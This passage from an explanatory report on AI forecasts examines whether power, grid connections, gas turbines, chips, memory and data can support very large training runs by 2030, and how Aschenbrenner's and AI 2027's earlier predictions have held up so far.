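Companies will probably keep building close to existing data centres, where they can find fibre-optic cables, skilled workers and customers. Spencer and Singh define a cluster as a group of data centres within about 100 km with a combined capacity of at least 500 MW. Clusters now hold about 60% of the world's capacity, and would hold more than 70% if developers built everything they have announced. In Virginia and Ohio, nearly all the planned capacity would go into existing clusters, while Texas would get several new ones.

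Local forecasts are also much less certain than the world total, because they can depend on a single project. The gigawatt-scale sites proposed in the Middle East would have about ten times the region's present data-centre capacity. Cancelling one of them could greatly change its country's forecast while barely affecting the world total.

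## Can the chips, data and power be supplied in time?

Every forecast for 2030 assumes that suppliers can deliver the chips, electrical transformers and power connections that companies order. In 2024, Epoch AI examined four possible limits on AI training: electric power, chip production, training data, and delays inside a cluster that adding chips can't remove. It estimated the largest training run each would allow in 2030, but mostly set aside whether companies would be willing to pay for such runs.

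The study concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. Training compute would reach that level by then if it kept growing fourfold a year, so the trend could continue until 2030. Power was the tightest limit, followed by chips.

| Limit | Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
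|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delay | Runs of up to about nine months | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

### From gigawatts to FLOP

The power available to a cluster limits its training run in a simple way:

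largest run = power × computation per unit of energy × length of run

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model that took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Meta used 16,000 H100s, which needed about 27 MW including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so power would have to grow only about 200-fold, to 6 GW.

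The assumption about longer runs is doubtful, since leading developers have reportedly settled on about two months. If the 2030 run lasted 72 days, as Meta's did, it would need about 17 GW. Chip efficiency has recently improved by 30–40% a year, faster than the 28% in the study, which would offset some of the extra power needed. With gains of 35% a year, a 72-day run would need about 11 GW.

The study's estimate of supply starts from the capacity of all US data centres, which was about 40 GW in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring that to about 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary computing would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied developer had a third of this and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have about 8 GW. That is only slightly more than the 6 GW needed, so power is the tightest limit in the study's estimate.

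Newer figures change this estimate in both directions. EPRI and Epoch AI project that AI in the US will need over 50 GW by 2030, rather than 30 GW. But Spencer and Singh report that inference now uses far more of AI's energy than training does, so a developer may not be able to spare 80% of its capacity for one run. If AI had 50 GW and the developer used 40% of its share for the run, the run would have about 6.6 GW.

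### Training across several sites

Few places can supply several gigawatts to one customer. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that sites for 1 GW data centres exist but that a 5 GW site would be hard to find. Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre hub in the US, had about 5 GW of capacity in 2024. Epoch AI expected the whole hub to reach about 10 GW by 2030, which a single 10 GW campus would match.

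Developers can get around this by dividing a training run among several sites. A model learns from its data in batches and updates its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after each batch. Each site can process part of a batch. The sites then exchange the changes they have calculated, so they all start the next batch with the same updated model.

The distance between data centres would still allow a very large training run. If an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre linked data centres across the US, each exchange of data between them would take at least 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run would have time for about 240 million exchanges, enough for 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

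The amount of data the sites exchange is a tighter constraint. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, one network switch available in 2024 would need about five seconds for each exchange, which would limit the training run to about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. But companies can lay more fibre and use many switches at once, at modest cost compared with the chips. Epoch AI estimated that these improvements, together with faster switches, would raise the limit to between 3 × 10^29 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

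In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says a key uncertainty in his power forecast is whether a training run can be divided among many sites, because 100 sites of 1 GW would be much easier to supply than one of 100 GW. Dividing the run helps with local shortages, but it doesn't reduce the total power needed, and each site still needs its own grid connection and transformers.

### Waiting for the grid

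A company can build a data centre in one to two years, but Spencer and Singh report that a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. With that wait, a developer that applied at the end of 2026 would be connected between late 2031 and late 2036. Many of the grid-connected sites for training in 2030 must therefore already be in the queue.

Transformers, which convert electricity to a voltage a site can use, take two to three years to arrive. They once took six to twelve months, according to Panorama's Italian report *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio*. New transmission lines in the US typically take about ten years.

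Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of projects, including power plants, batteries and data centres, are waiting for grid connections, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency estimates that better grid technology and more flexible connections could allow up to 1,600 GW of these projects to connect in the near term. With a flexible connection, a customer gets power sooner but agrees to use less when the grid is under strain. A data centre that shut down for 100 hours a year would lose only about 1% of its working time in exchange for starting years earlier.

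The rating agency Moody's estimates that US data centres will also need 45 GW of new power plants by 2030, at a cost of $110 billion (The Straits Times, *America’s AI boom needs $140b in new power plants, new estimate shows*, 2026). More than 30 GW would burn natural gas, and most of the rest would be solar power and energy storage. Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster alone would need more than twice that total.

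Moody's expects the new plants to add $25–30 billion a year to US electricity costs, of which data centres would pay up to $15 billion directly. Regulators are taking longer to decide who should pay the rest, which could delay projects. Local opposition can also delay them. Spencer and Singh cite a count of 20 US projects, worth $98 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025.

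### Building power plants on site

Some developers plan to avoid the queue by generating their own electricity, usually from gas. Tom's Hardware reports that US data centres have about 180 GW of their own power supply planned or under construction. In April, Spencer and Singh examined an earlier list and counted only 5.6 GW of on-site gas plants under construction worldwide, with more than 70 GW in development and another 21 GW proposed. Satellite images of 50 GW of these projects showed that work had not begun on three-quarters of that capacity in February 2026.

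The IEA expects on-site gas capacity to reach only 15–27 GW worldwide by 2030. That would supply 9–20 GW of data centres, because a site that makes its own electricity needs spare turbines. A gas turbine is typically available 85–95% of the time, while data centre operators usually want power at least 99.999% of the time, or all but about five minutes a year.

Suppose a 1 GW data centre runs on ten 100 MW gas turbines, each available 90% of the time, and that they fail independently. All ten will be working only 35% of the time. With 13 turbines, at least ten will be working 97% of the time. With 17, the site will be short of power for about an hour a year. The IEA likewise estimates that these sites need 30–70% more capacity than the data centre uses. Spare turbines don't help if the gas pipeline fails, so a site may also need stored fuel.

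AI's power demand can also change abruptly, because thousands of chips can start or stop work together. In one case, the load of a training block jumped from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A typical turbine takes about a minute to change its output by half its capacity, so the site needs batteries to supply the difference.

All this makes on-site power expensive. Spencer and Singh estimate that it costs $180–220 per megawatt-hour in the US if turbines are available 85% of the time, while large customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid electricity. But paying $200 instead of $70 would add only about $24 billion a year to the cost of running $1 trillion of data centres, roughly a tenth of what they would have to earn. A developer might accept that extra cost to open a year earlier.

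On-site plants can also be temporary. A data centre in Tennessee started with more than 400 MW of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025, then used fewer once it had a 150 MW grid connection and batteries.

The war in the Middle East has made gas less dependable outside the US. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) says disruptions to gas markets have raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions. Even before the war, gas in Europe cost about three times the $4 per million British thermal units that Spencer and Singh assume for cheap US gas. This helps explain why almost all the on-site projects are American.

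### Could shale gas power 100 GW?

Aschenbrenner argues that the US could power even his largest cluster with its own gas. In 2024, the Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania produced about 36 billion cubic feet a day. *Situational Awareness* estimates that that gas could generate nearly 150 GW with ordinary generators, or 250 GW with combined-cycle plants, which use the waste heat from a gas turbine to drive a second turbine.

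For a 100 GW cluster, he estimates that companies would need about 1,200 new wells. Each rig can drill about three wells a month, so 40 rigs would take ten months. The Marcellus field had about 40 rigs at the time and about 80 in 2019, so he considers this manageable.

His own figures imply somewhat more drilling. If a new well produces 10 million cubic feet a day, 1,200 wells produce 12 billion, enough for about 50 GW with ordinary generators or 83 GW with combined-cycle plants. Reaching 100 GW would take roughly 1,440 to 2,400 wells, or 12 to 20 months of drilling with 40 rigs. That is still fast enough to reach 100 GW by 2030, although companies would also have to build pipelines or put the power plants near the wells.

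The shortage of turbines is much more serious. Aschenbrenner called generators and turbines "the harder part" but thought companies could build 100 GW of gas plants for about $100 billion, and that combined-cycle plants would take about two years to build. Spencer and Singh now estimate that turbine capacity costs $1,450–2,500 per kilowatt, or $145–250 billion for 100 GW, excluding spares.

The leading manufacturers can make only 50–60 GW of gas turbines a year, so a 100 GW cluster would need almost two years of their combined output, or two to three and a half years with 30–70% spare capacity. Many other customers want the same turbines. US buyers ordered about 54 GW in 2025, just over 40% of the market, which implies worldwide orders of around 130 GW, more than twice what the manufacturers can make in a year. Only about a tenth of the US orders were clearly for data centres' own use.

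Waiting times for gas turbines have reached five years or more. A turbine ordered at the end of 2026 might not arrive until after 2031, so Aschenbrenner's plan would probably miss its date even with plenty of gas. Developers could buy other customers' places in the queue, or use smaller engines, fuel cells, solar panels and batteries. Data-centre companies also have agreements linked to about 45 GW of small nuclear reactors, but these are unlikely to help much by then because the first are due only around 2030.

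The task looks more manageable if chips keep becoming more efficient, because Aschenbrenner's 100 million H100-equivalents would then need 17–23 GW. Even then, running them entirely on gas would take 22–39 GW of turbines, including spares, which is at least as much as the IEA expects all data centres to have on site by 2030. A developer would probably need grid power for a large part of the cluster.

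### Packaging and memory

Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. If the chips achieved 40% of that rate, 20 million of them would finish the run in about 145 days.

The study projected that production of AI chips would grow by 30–100% a year and that new chips would become 44% faster each year. It then subtracted the chips that other developers would own and the chips needed to serve customers. In the middle case, one developer could train a model on 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. Aschenbrenner's 2030 cluster would be the same size, so if the estimate is right, chip production would allow it and power would be the greater obstacle.

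AI chip production was limited mainly by advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and by the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory chips that feed data to the processors. Etching processors onto silicon wafers was less of a constraint, because AI chips used only a small part of TSMC's most advanced wafer capacity. TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, and one forecast at the time was that high-bandwidth memory production would grow by 45% a year to 2028.

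Memory has since become much scarcer. Spencer and Singh report that prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Leading AI systems had less than 150 gigabytes of this memory in 2023 and should have more than 1,000 by 2027. High-bandwidth memory also takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory.

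Analysts expect the shortage to last until at least late 2027, because new factories take time to build. Until then, they think supply can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year. The IEA's November outlook is less definite about when the shortage will end. Asianet Newsable reports that the agency expects this and other shortages to persist "in the coming years".

A shortage that ended in late 2027 would leave about two years to make chips for a cluster in 2030. If it lasted until 2029, a developer could still build a very large cluster, but only by taking chips from its customers or outbidding its competitors.

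Aschenbrenner expected packaging and memory to be the main short-term constraints, but he thought manufacturers could expand them fairly easily. TSMC would need dozens of new factories, at about $20 billion each, to make the hundreds of millions of chips a year that he forecast. He thought the expansion could cost more than $1 trillion once memory, packaging and networking were included. He worried more that TSMC wouldn't try, since it expected AI demand to grow by "only" 50% a year. TSMC has reason to be cautious, because it would be left with the factories if demand fell.

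The war has also affected chipmaking. Chip factories use helium to cool equipment and prevent contamination, and Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the war damaged its plants. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea had bought more than half of their helium from the Gulf. They have kept producing chips by using stored helium and buying from other suppliers, which gives them time but doesn't replace the lost helium output.

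### Text, pictures and practice problems

To convert data into training compute, Epoch AI used two rules of thumb. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and a developer gets the best results from a given amount of compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. If D is the number of tokens, the model should have D/20 parameters, so

training compute = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

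The study estimated that the indexed web contained about 500 trillion tokens of unique text in 2024, over 30 times as much as the largest known training set. Using all of it would support a training run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, less than half the 2030 target of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. A run of that size would need about 820 trillion tokens.

Images and video could supply the rest. The internet has perhaps 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image or second were worth 22 tokens, they would add 440 trillion tokens, bringing the total to 940 trillion, enough for a training run of nearly 3 × 10^29 FLOP. But the study's plausible values for each image or second ranged from 2 to 290 tokens, and visual data may do little to improve a model's reasoning. Developers also discard much of the web as low-quality, though they can train on the better material several times. Because of these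 uncertainties, the estimate for data has the widest range of the four.

Developers can also train models on synthetic data, meaning text that other models have written. This works best where an answer is easier to check than to produce. A model can write many versions of a program, for example, and the developer can keep those that pass tests. The study estimated that producing high-quality synthetic data might take about as much compute as the training itself. Doubling the total compute would set back a trend of fourfold annual growth by only six months.

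Models that learn too much from other models' output can get worse, a problem called model collapse. In 2024, nobody had shown that such synthetic data worked for the main stage of training at the largest scale. Epoch AI therefore left it out of its estimates.

Reinforcement learning, which produced many of the gains of 2025, also reduces the need for human text. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the approaches that worked. Developers need good problems and enough computing power for all the attempts. Where a program can't check the answers, as with legal advice, developers still depend on human examples or judgements.

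### Why more chips cannot always shorten a run

A developer can use more chips to process a batch faster, but must process the batches one after another, because each starts from the model the last one produced. Within a batch, the data must pass through the model's layers in order, forwards to produce a prediction and then backwards to calculate the corrections. Chips need time to start each calculation and exchange the results. Epoch AI estimated that, in a very large cluster, each batch takes at least about 400 microseconds per layer.

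If a model has 700 layers, each batch takes at least 0.28 seconds, so a nine-month run has time for about 83 million batches. At 60 million tokens per batch, the model can train on 5 quadrillion tokens, which limits the run to about 7.5 × 10^30 FLOP, no matter how many chips are added.

Larger batches would help up to a point. They give a more accurate estimate of how to change the model, just as a poll of 10,000 people is more accurate than one of 100. But polling a million people adds little more accuracy, and the same is true of very large batches. Epoch AI thought the useful batch size might grow with the model, which would raise the limit. Faster connections between chips and models with fewer layers would also help.

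Even the low end of the study's range for this limit, 3 × 10^30 FLOP, is 15 times the compute of the training run it projected for 2030. At fourfold growth a year, training compute would reach that level about two years later.

### The largest runs and the whole industry

Epoch AI found that the largest training runs could stay on trend to 2030, while the IEA found that shortages are already making rapid growth in data-centre electricity use less likely. Both findings can be right, because a developer that takes a larger share of the industry's chips and power can increase its training runs faster than the industry grows.

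The IEA's forecast for AI chip shipments, however, implies growth of about 17% a year, well below the 30–100% in the 2024 study. Part of the gap may arise because the IEA counts whole AI chips, while Epoch AI counts the pieces of silicon inside them. Some newer chips contain two large pieces where older ones had one.

Even the IEA's forecast leaves room for a very large training run. Panorama reports that more than three-quarters of the 120 GW of new data-centre capacity it expects by 2030 will be for AI, or over 90 GW. A 10 GW run would use about 11% of that. Aschenbrenner's cluster would use about 19–26% if it needed 17–23 GW, close to the most that Epoch AI thought one developer could put into a single run. If it needed 100 GW, it would take more than all the new AI capacity in the world.

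The largest training run cannot keep taking a bigger share of the world's AI capacity indefinitely. In 2025, a run that drew 100–250 MW used less than 1% of the 30 GW available worldwide. If the power for the largest run grows 2.1-fold a year and AI capacity grows 25% a year, in line with the IEA's forecast for AI electricity use, that share will reach roughly 4–11% in 2030. At the same rates, it would reach roughly 60–150% in 2035. Staying on trend through the early 2030s would therefore require total AI capacity to grow much faster, and companies would have to start building the new factories and power lines for it well before 2030.

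## How have the forecasts fared so far?

Aschenbrenner gave figures for 2026 as well as 2030, so part of his forecast can already be checked. The AI Futures Project and several groups of experts also made forecasts for 2025 and 2026 that can now be compared with events.

### Aschenbrenner's markers for 2026

| His marker for 2026 | Nearest measured value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster draws about 1 GW and has 1 million H100-equivalents | Colossus 2: about 946 MW and 1.5 million H100-equivalents | Met |
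| $500 billion of AI investment in the year | $720–740 billion of capex planned by four companies, partly for other purposes | Met |
| AI uses power equal to 5% of US electricity production | Rough estimates of 4.4–5.3% | Not measurable |
| One large company earns AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | About $65 billion a year at Anthropic in September | Missed |

Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at about 946 MW in September, close enough to count as 1 GW. That figure covers the whole site, whose chips the owner may divide among several jobs, but Aschenbrenner meant a cluster for training. This was also the easiest marker to forecast. *Situational Awareness* mentioned a 1 GW data-centre campus that Amazon had already bought. It also mentioned rumours of a 1 GW cluster in Kuwait, equivalent to 1.4 million H100s, for about 2026, which were close to right except about the country.

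About 65% of Amazon's third-quarter spending went to AWS. If all four companies put that share of their planned capex into AI, they would spend about $475 billion on it, and all other companies together would need to add only about $25 billion to reach the $500 billion marker.

Nobody meters AI's electricity use separately. The IEA's figures imply that AI-focused data centres used about 150 TWh worldwide in 2025. Growth of 25–50% would bring that to roughly 190–225 TWh in 2026, equal to 4.4–5.3% of US electricity production. Aschenbrenner's forecast of 5% also compared worldwide demand with US production. Counting only AI use within the US would roughly halve the percentage.

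Aschenbrenner expected the $100 billion in revenue to come first at a company like Google or Microsoft. Neither regularly publishes its AI revenue, but in the third quarter Google Cloud and Azure were each earning only $120–135 billion at an annual rate from all their services. He got his date by assuming that revenue would keep doubling every six months, as OpenAI's had. Five doublings from OpenAI's $2 billion in February 2024 give $64 billion in August 2026, almost exactly what Anthropic was earning. He reached $100 billion by rounding up twice.

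The industry's revenue has grown faster than he assumed, which was a doubling every six months, or fourfold growth a year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts revenue growth for the leading developers, excluding Google, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in the first part of 2026. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $100 billion a year by July. OpenAI's growth has stalled more recently, which shows how quickly the rate can change.

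### Two outside checks of the essay

In June 2025, an outside audit compared the essay's claims with public data. The auditor started from an estimate that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and drew a line rising by half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year. On that line, a model released *t* years after GPT-4 should have used

training compute = 2.1 × 10^25 × 10^(0.5*t*)

The auditor drew similar lines for the largest cluster, investment, chips, electricity and revenue, then compared each with the nearest published figure. Total investment was on trend, with Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft planning to spend about $320 billion in 2025, compared with $300 billion on the line. The largest cluster was behind, since the biggest training jobs anyone could confirm used 100,000–150,000 chips and the line had reached 300,000. Revenue was several months behind, with OpenAI reaching $10 billion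 a year in June 2025, although Microsoft had reported AI revenue of $13 billion a year in January.

The audit makes some of the totals look closer to the forecasts than they were. The auditor brought the estimate of AI's electricity use close to the expected 3% of US supply by including 7–9 GW that companies had contracted for but were not yet using. By the audit's own figures, AI chips took 6–7% of TSMC's leading-edge output, well short of the mid-teens on the trend line, but the auditor still counted this marker as met.

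The estimates for algorithms are weaker still. They multiply published savings from three sources: better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters), designs that run only part of a model for each token, and better training data. The result is a gain of 3.5- to 10-fold since GPT-4, which the auditor spread over 15 months to get 0.4–0.8 OOMs a year. But GPT-4 had come out 27 months before the audit, and over that period the same gains amount to only 0.24–0.44 OOMs a year, below the 0.5 that Aschenbrenner assumed. The savings are also doubtful, because few of the optimisers that do well in papers are used in large training runs.

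For "unhobbling", the auditor had to use judgement to convert test scores into compute. Reinforcement learning, for example, raised one DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%, with no change to the main stage of training. Nobody knows how much extra compute would have had the same effect. The audit's estimate of 0.2–0.9 OOMs a year includes Aschenbrenner's half an OOM, but the range is so wide that this is only weak support for his figure.

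*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) is a second check, based on evidence up to May 2026. Dubach credits Aschenbrenner with expecting models that think at length before they answer, which OpenAI released later in 2024, and with naming power as the main constraint before most of the industry did. Aschenbrenner also predicted that models would master GPQA Diamond, the test of doctoral-level science questions, within "the next generation or two". One model had scored 94.3% on it by May 2026.

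His political forecasts did much worse. He expected the US government to absorb the leading AI companies into a national project by 2027 or 2028 and to tighten its controls on chip exports. By May 2026 there was no such project, and the government had loosened the controls. Dubach thinks Aschenbrenner's method suits quantities with regular trends, such as computing and capital spending, and fails where elections and coalitions decide the outcome. Dubach also says that a careful reader of industry research could have worked out most of the successful forecasts, and that Aschenbrenner added a timeline in which they all built on one another.

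### An AI that can do a researcher's work by 2027

The most important forecast for superintelligence is Aschenbrenner's, that AI could do a researcher's work by the end of 2027. That deadline has not passed, and the forecast is hard to score because he called it plausible without giving a probability.

AI systems could not do all of AI research on their own in autumn 2026. METR's report on Anthropic, the most detailed evidence so far, found that AI mostly helps human researchers instead of working alone. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the report concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

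AI may still be speeding up work at Anthropic considerably. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Staff told METR that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because the answers came from quick Slack polls and because making each person faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also warned that the index behind its estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it is.

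Others dispute how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Both could be right, since spending also pays for staff and for experiments that don't count as training compute.

Outsiders can't settle the question because of Anthropic's redactions, but McCandlish argued that publishing the evidence would help competitors speed up too. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much", and notes that critics also question METR's independence because it needs Anthropic's cooperation. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models, according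 to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR did criticise Anthropic on one point, concluding that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

This evidence does not yet show whether Aschenbrenner's forecast is right. The researchers who saw the most data found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months. But they had little confidence in that conclusion, and they had changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times during the review.

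### "AI 2027", graded by its authors

The AI Futures Project made more detailed predictions than Aschenbrenner. Its April 2025 scenario gave test scores, revenues and company valuations for particular months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each quantity had moved with the pace in the scenario. Across all categories, they found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

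The average hides large differences:

| Quantity | AI 2027's prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Central path of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the pace |

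The time-horizon result depends on which curve they use. An error in the graph they originally published made the predicted growth too steep, and actual progress has been only 0.66 times as fast as that graph predicted. Naam calculates that the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times longer than what AI can reliably do on real work inside AI companies. A forecast can be accurate for METR's tidy tasks and still be far off for ordinary work.

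A slower pace delays the scenario's later events. In the scenario, AI is on the verge of fully automating coding at the start of 2027, about 21 months after April 2025, and reaches superintelligence at the end of that year, after about 33 months. At 65% of that pace, these events would take 32 and 51 months, putting them at about the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029. In July 2026, after more data had come in, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace to roughly 75%, which would bring the dates forward to about August 2027 and December 2028.

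In February, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had projected, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. In November, they concluded that, if METR is right about Anthropic, the speedup had reached the level the scenario projected for five months later. This reversal therefore rests largely on one heavily redacted report. The November finding also surprised well-informed people such as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who, thezvi reports, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

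The authors graded their own predictions, and they chose which ones to count, how to group them and how to judge unclear cases. Publishing the results in a spreadsheet suggests some restraint, as does averaging across categories, since averaging across individual predictions would have given a more flattering 75%. Some of their inputs are also guesses. For example, they thought that no company had done a training run much larger than that of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, but said they were very uncertain because companies keep such figures secret.

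### Forecasts that were too slow

Most other forecasters underestimated progress, and Todd found that superforecasters did so the most. Company leaders were the only group that was generally too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Some forecasts were much too low. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and was 94% in September 2026. Most of the panel also expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that level in the summer.

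Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the number of problems a model can solve, and he now thinks forecasters should consider it as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

But some forecasts were accurate or too optimistic. Forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey in which forecasters predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, when the best score was 81%. Todd may also have been too optimistic in expecting the leading developers' revenue to reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026.

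Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In September 2025, Epoch AI said that models showed little improvement with scale at autonomously proving substantive new theorems. It therefore had no trend to extrapolate, though it thought such proofs were plausible before 2030. AI researchers had been much more pessimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In 2000, a mathematics institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

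OpenAI claimed to have solved one of them in September 2026, and by October its AI had reportedly solved hundreds of other open problems. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed the prize result, and doing so could take years. Even if that proof fails, the smaller results suggest that AI went from little visible progress to original mathematics in about a year. This change was much faster than Epoch AI's method could have predicted, although it came in a field where a computer can often check the answer.

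An older forecast is often cited as too slow, but the evidence for this is weaker. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, extrapolated the growth of effective compute to estimate when it would reach the amount needed for AGI. Nobody knew that amount, so she took a weighted average of five guesses, including one based on the computing capacity of the human brain. Her central estimate for AGI fell in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of her assumptions held up well but that her date "no longer seems plausible". However, AGI has not arrived, so her date is being compared with newer forecasts rather than with an outcome, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still give a date almost as late.

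### What success on spending and clusters tells us about superintelligence

Aschenbrenner's most accurate forecasts were of quantities that companies can raise by deciding to spend more. These forecasts could have been wrong, because investors could have lost patience in 2025. But they test the early steps in his argument, from revenue to investment to computing power, and provide little evidence about whether AI research will become self-sustaining.

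Epoch AI's milder forecast also implies gigawatt clusters at about this time, so we can't tell from Colossus 2 which of the two forecasts is right. Suppose someone gave superintelligence by 2030 a 10% chance, and thought a 1 GW cluster in 2026 was 90% likely if superintelligence was coming by then and 60% likely if it wasn't. Seeing the cluster would raise their estimate to only about 14%. If they thought the cluster was equally likely in both cases, seeing it shouldn't change their estimate at all.

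A failure would have been more informative. If the largest cluster had stalled at 100,000 chips, Aschenbrenner's timetable would have become much less plausible, because he expects AGI to need far more computing power than a cluster of that size provides.

The mathematical results and the speed-up at Anthropic are more relevant, because they concern what AI can do. But both come from work with clear goals and answers that people or programs can check. A stronger test would be whether an AI company could let its models choose its research directions for several months without falling behind its competitors.

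## When does extrapolating a trend mislead?

Forecasters often start from the recent trend. Epoch AI recommends measuring how fast something has grown, asking why, and assuming the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason it can't. The method has worked for training compute, which has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Extending the 2020 trend would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 fairly accurately.

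Predictions that AI progress was about to stall have often been wrong. The psychologist Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, though part of his complaint was about reliability, which is still a problem. In late 2024, journalists reported that researchers at leading companies were disappointed by their larger models. Epoch AI then found that GPT-4.5 scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on the GPQA science questions, compared with the usual gain of about 14% from ten times the compute.

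People remember trends that lasted more easily than trends that broke. In 2018, OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than tenfold a year since 2012. That rate came from six years of data, but it was a poor guide to the next seven. Tenfold annual growth would have increased compute 10-million-fold over those seven years, while fourfold annual growth gives an increase of about 16,000-fold, roughly 600 times less.

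### Exponentials and S-curves

Many things grow exponentially at first and then level off, tracing an S-curve. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first quadruples every year. If it has a ceiling *K*, its value after *t* years is

value = K / (1 + (K − 1)/4^t)

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 64 | 60 |
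| 4 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |

After three years, the lowest figure is 6% below the highest, a smaller gap than the error in most measurements of AI. Four years later, the highest is 17 times the lowest. A forecaster with three years of data could fit all three curves about equally well, so METR doesn't try to estimate a ceiling for its time horizons.

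This is a reason to doubt any long extrapolation, but it doesn't show when growth will slow. The New Atlantis is right that "what can't go on forever, won't", but estimating a date requires other information, such as how much money exists. Epoch's projected $200 billion cluster for 2030 would cost less than 1% of US GDP. If the cost of the largest cluster then doubled every year, it would exceed today's US GDP by 2038, so spending growth has to slow before then. This calculation doesn't show that it must slow before 2030.

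A new method can also start a new S-curve as an old one flattens. Developers got large gains from reinforcement learning in 2025, when bigger training runs on ordinary text were bringing less improvement than before. Another such method may not arrive in time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), whose international report on AI safety drew on more than 100 experts, consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

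### Small errors in the growth rate

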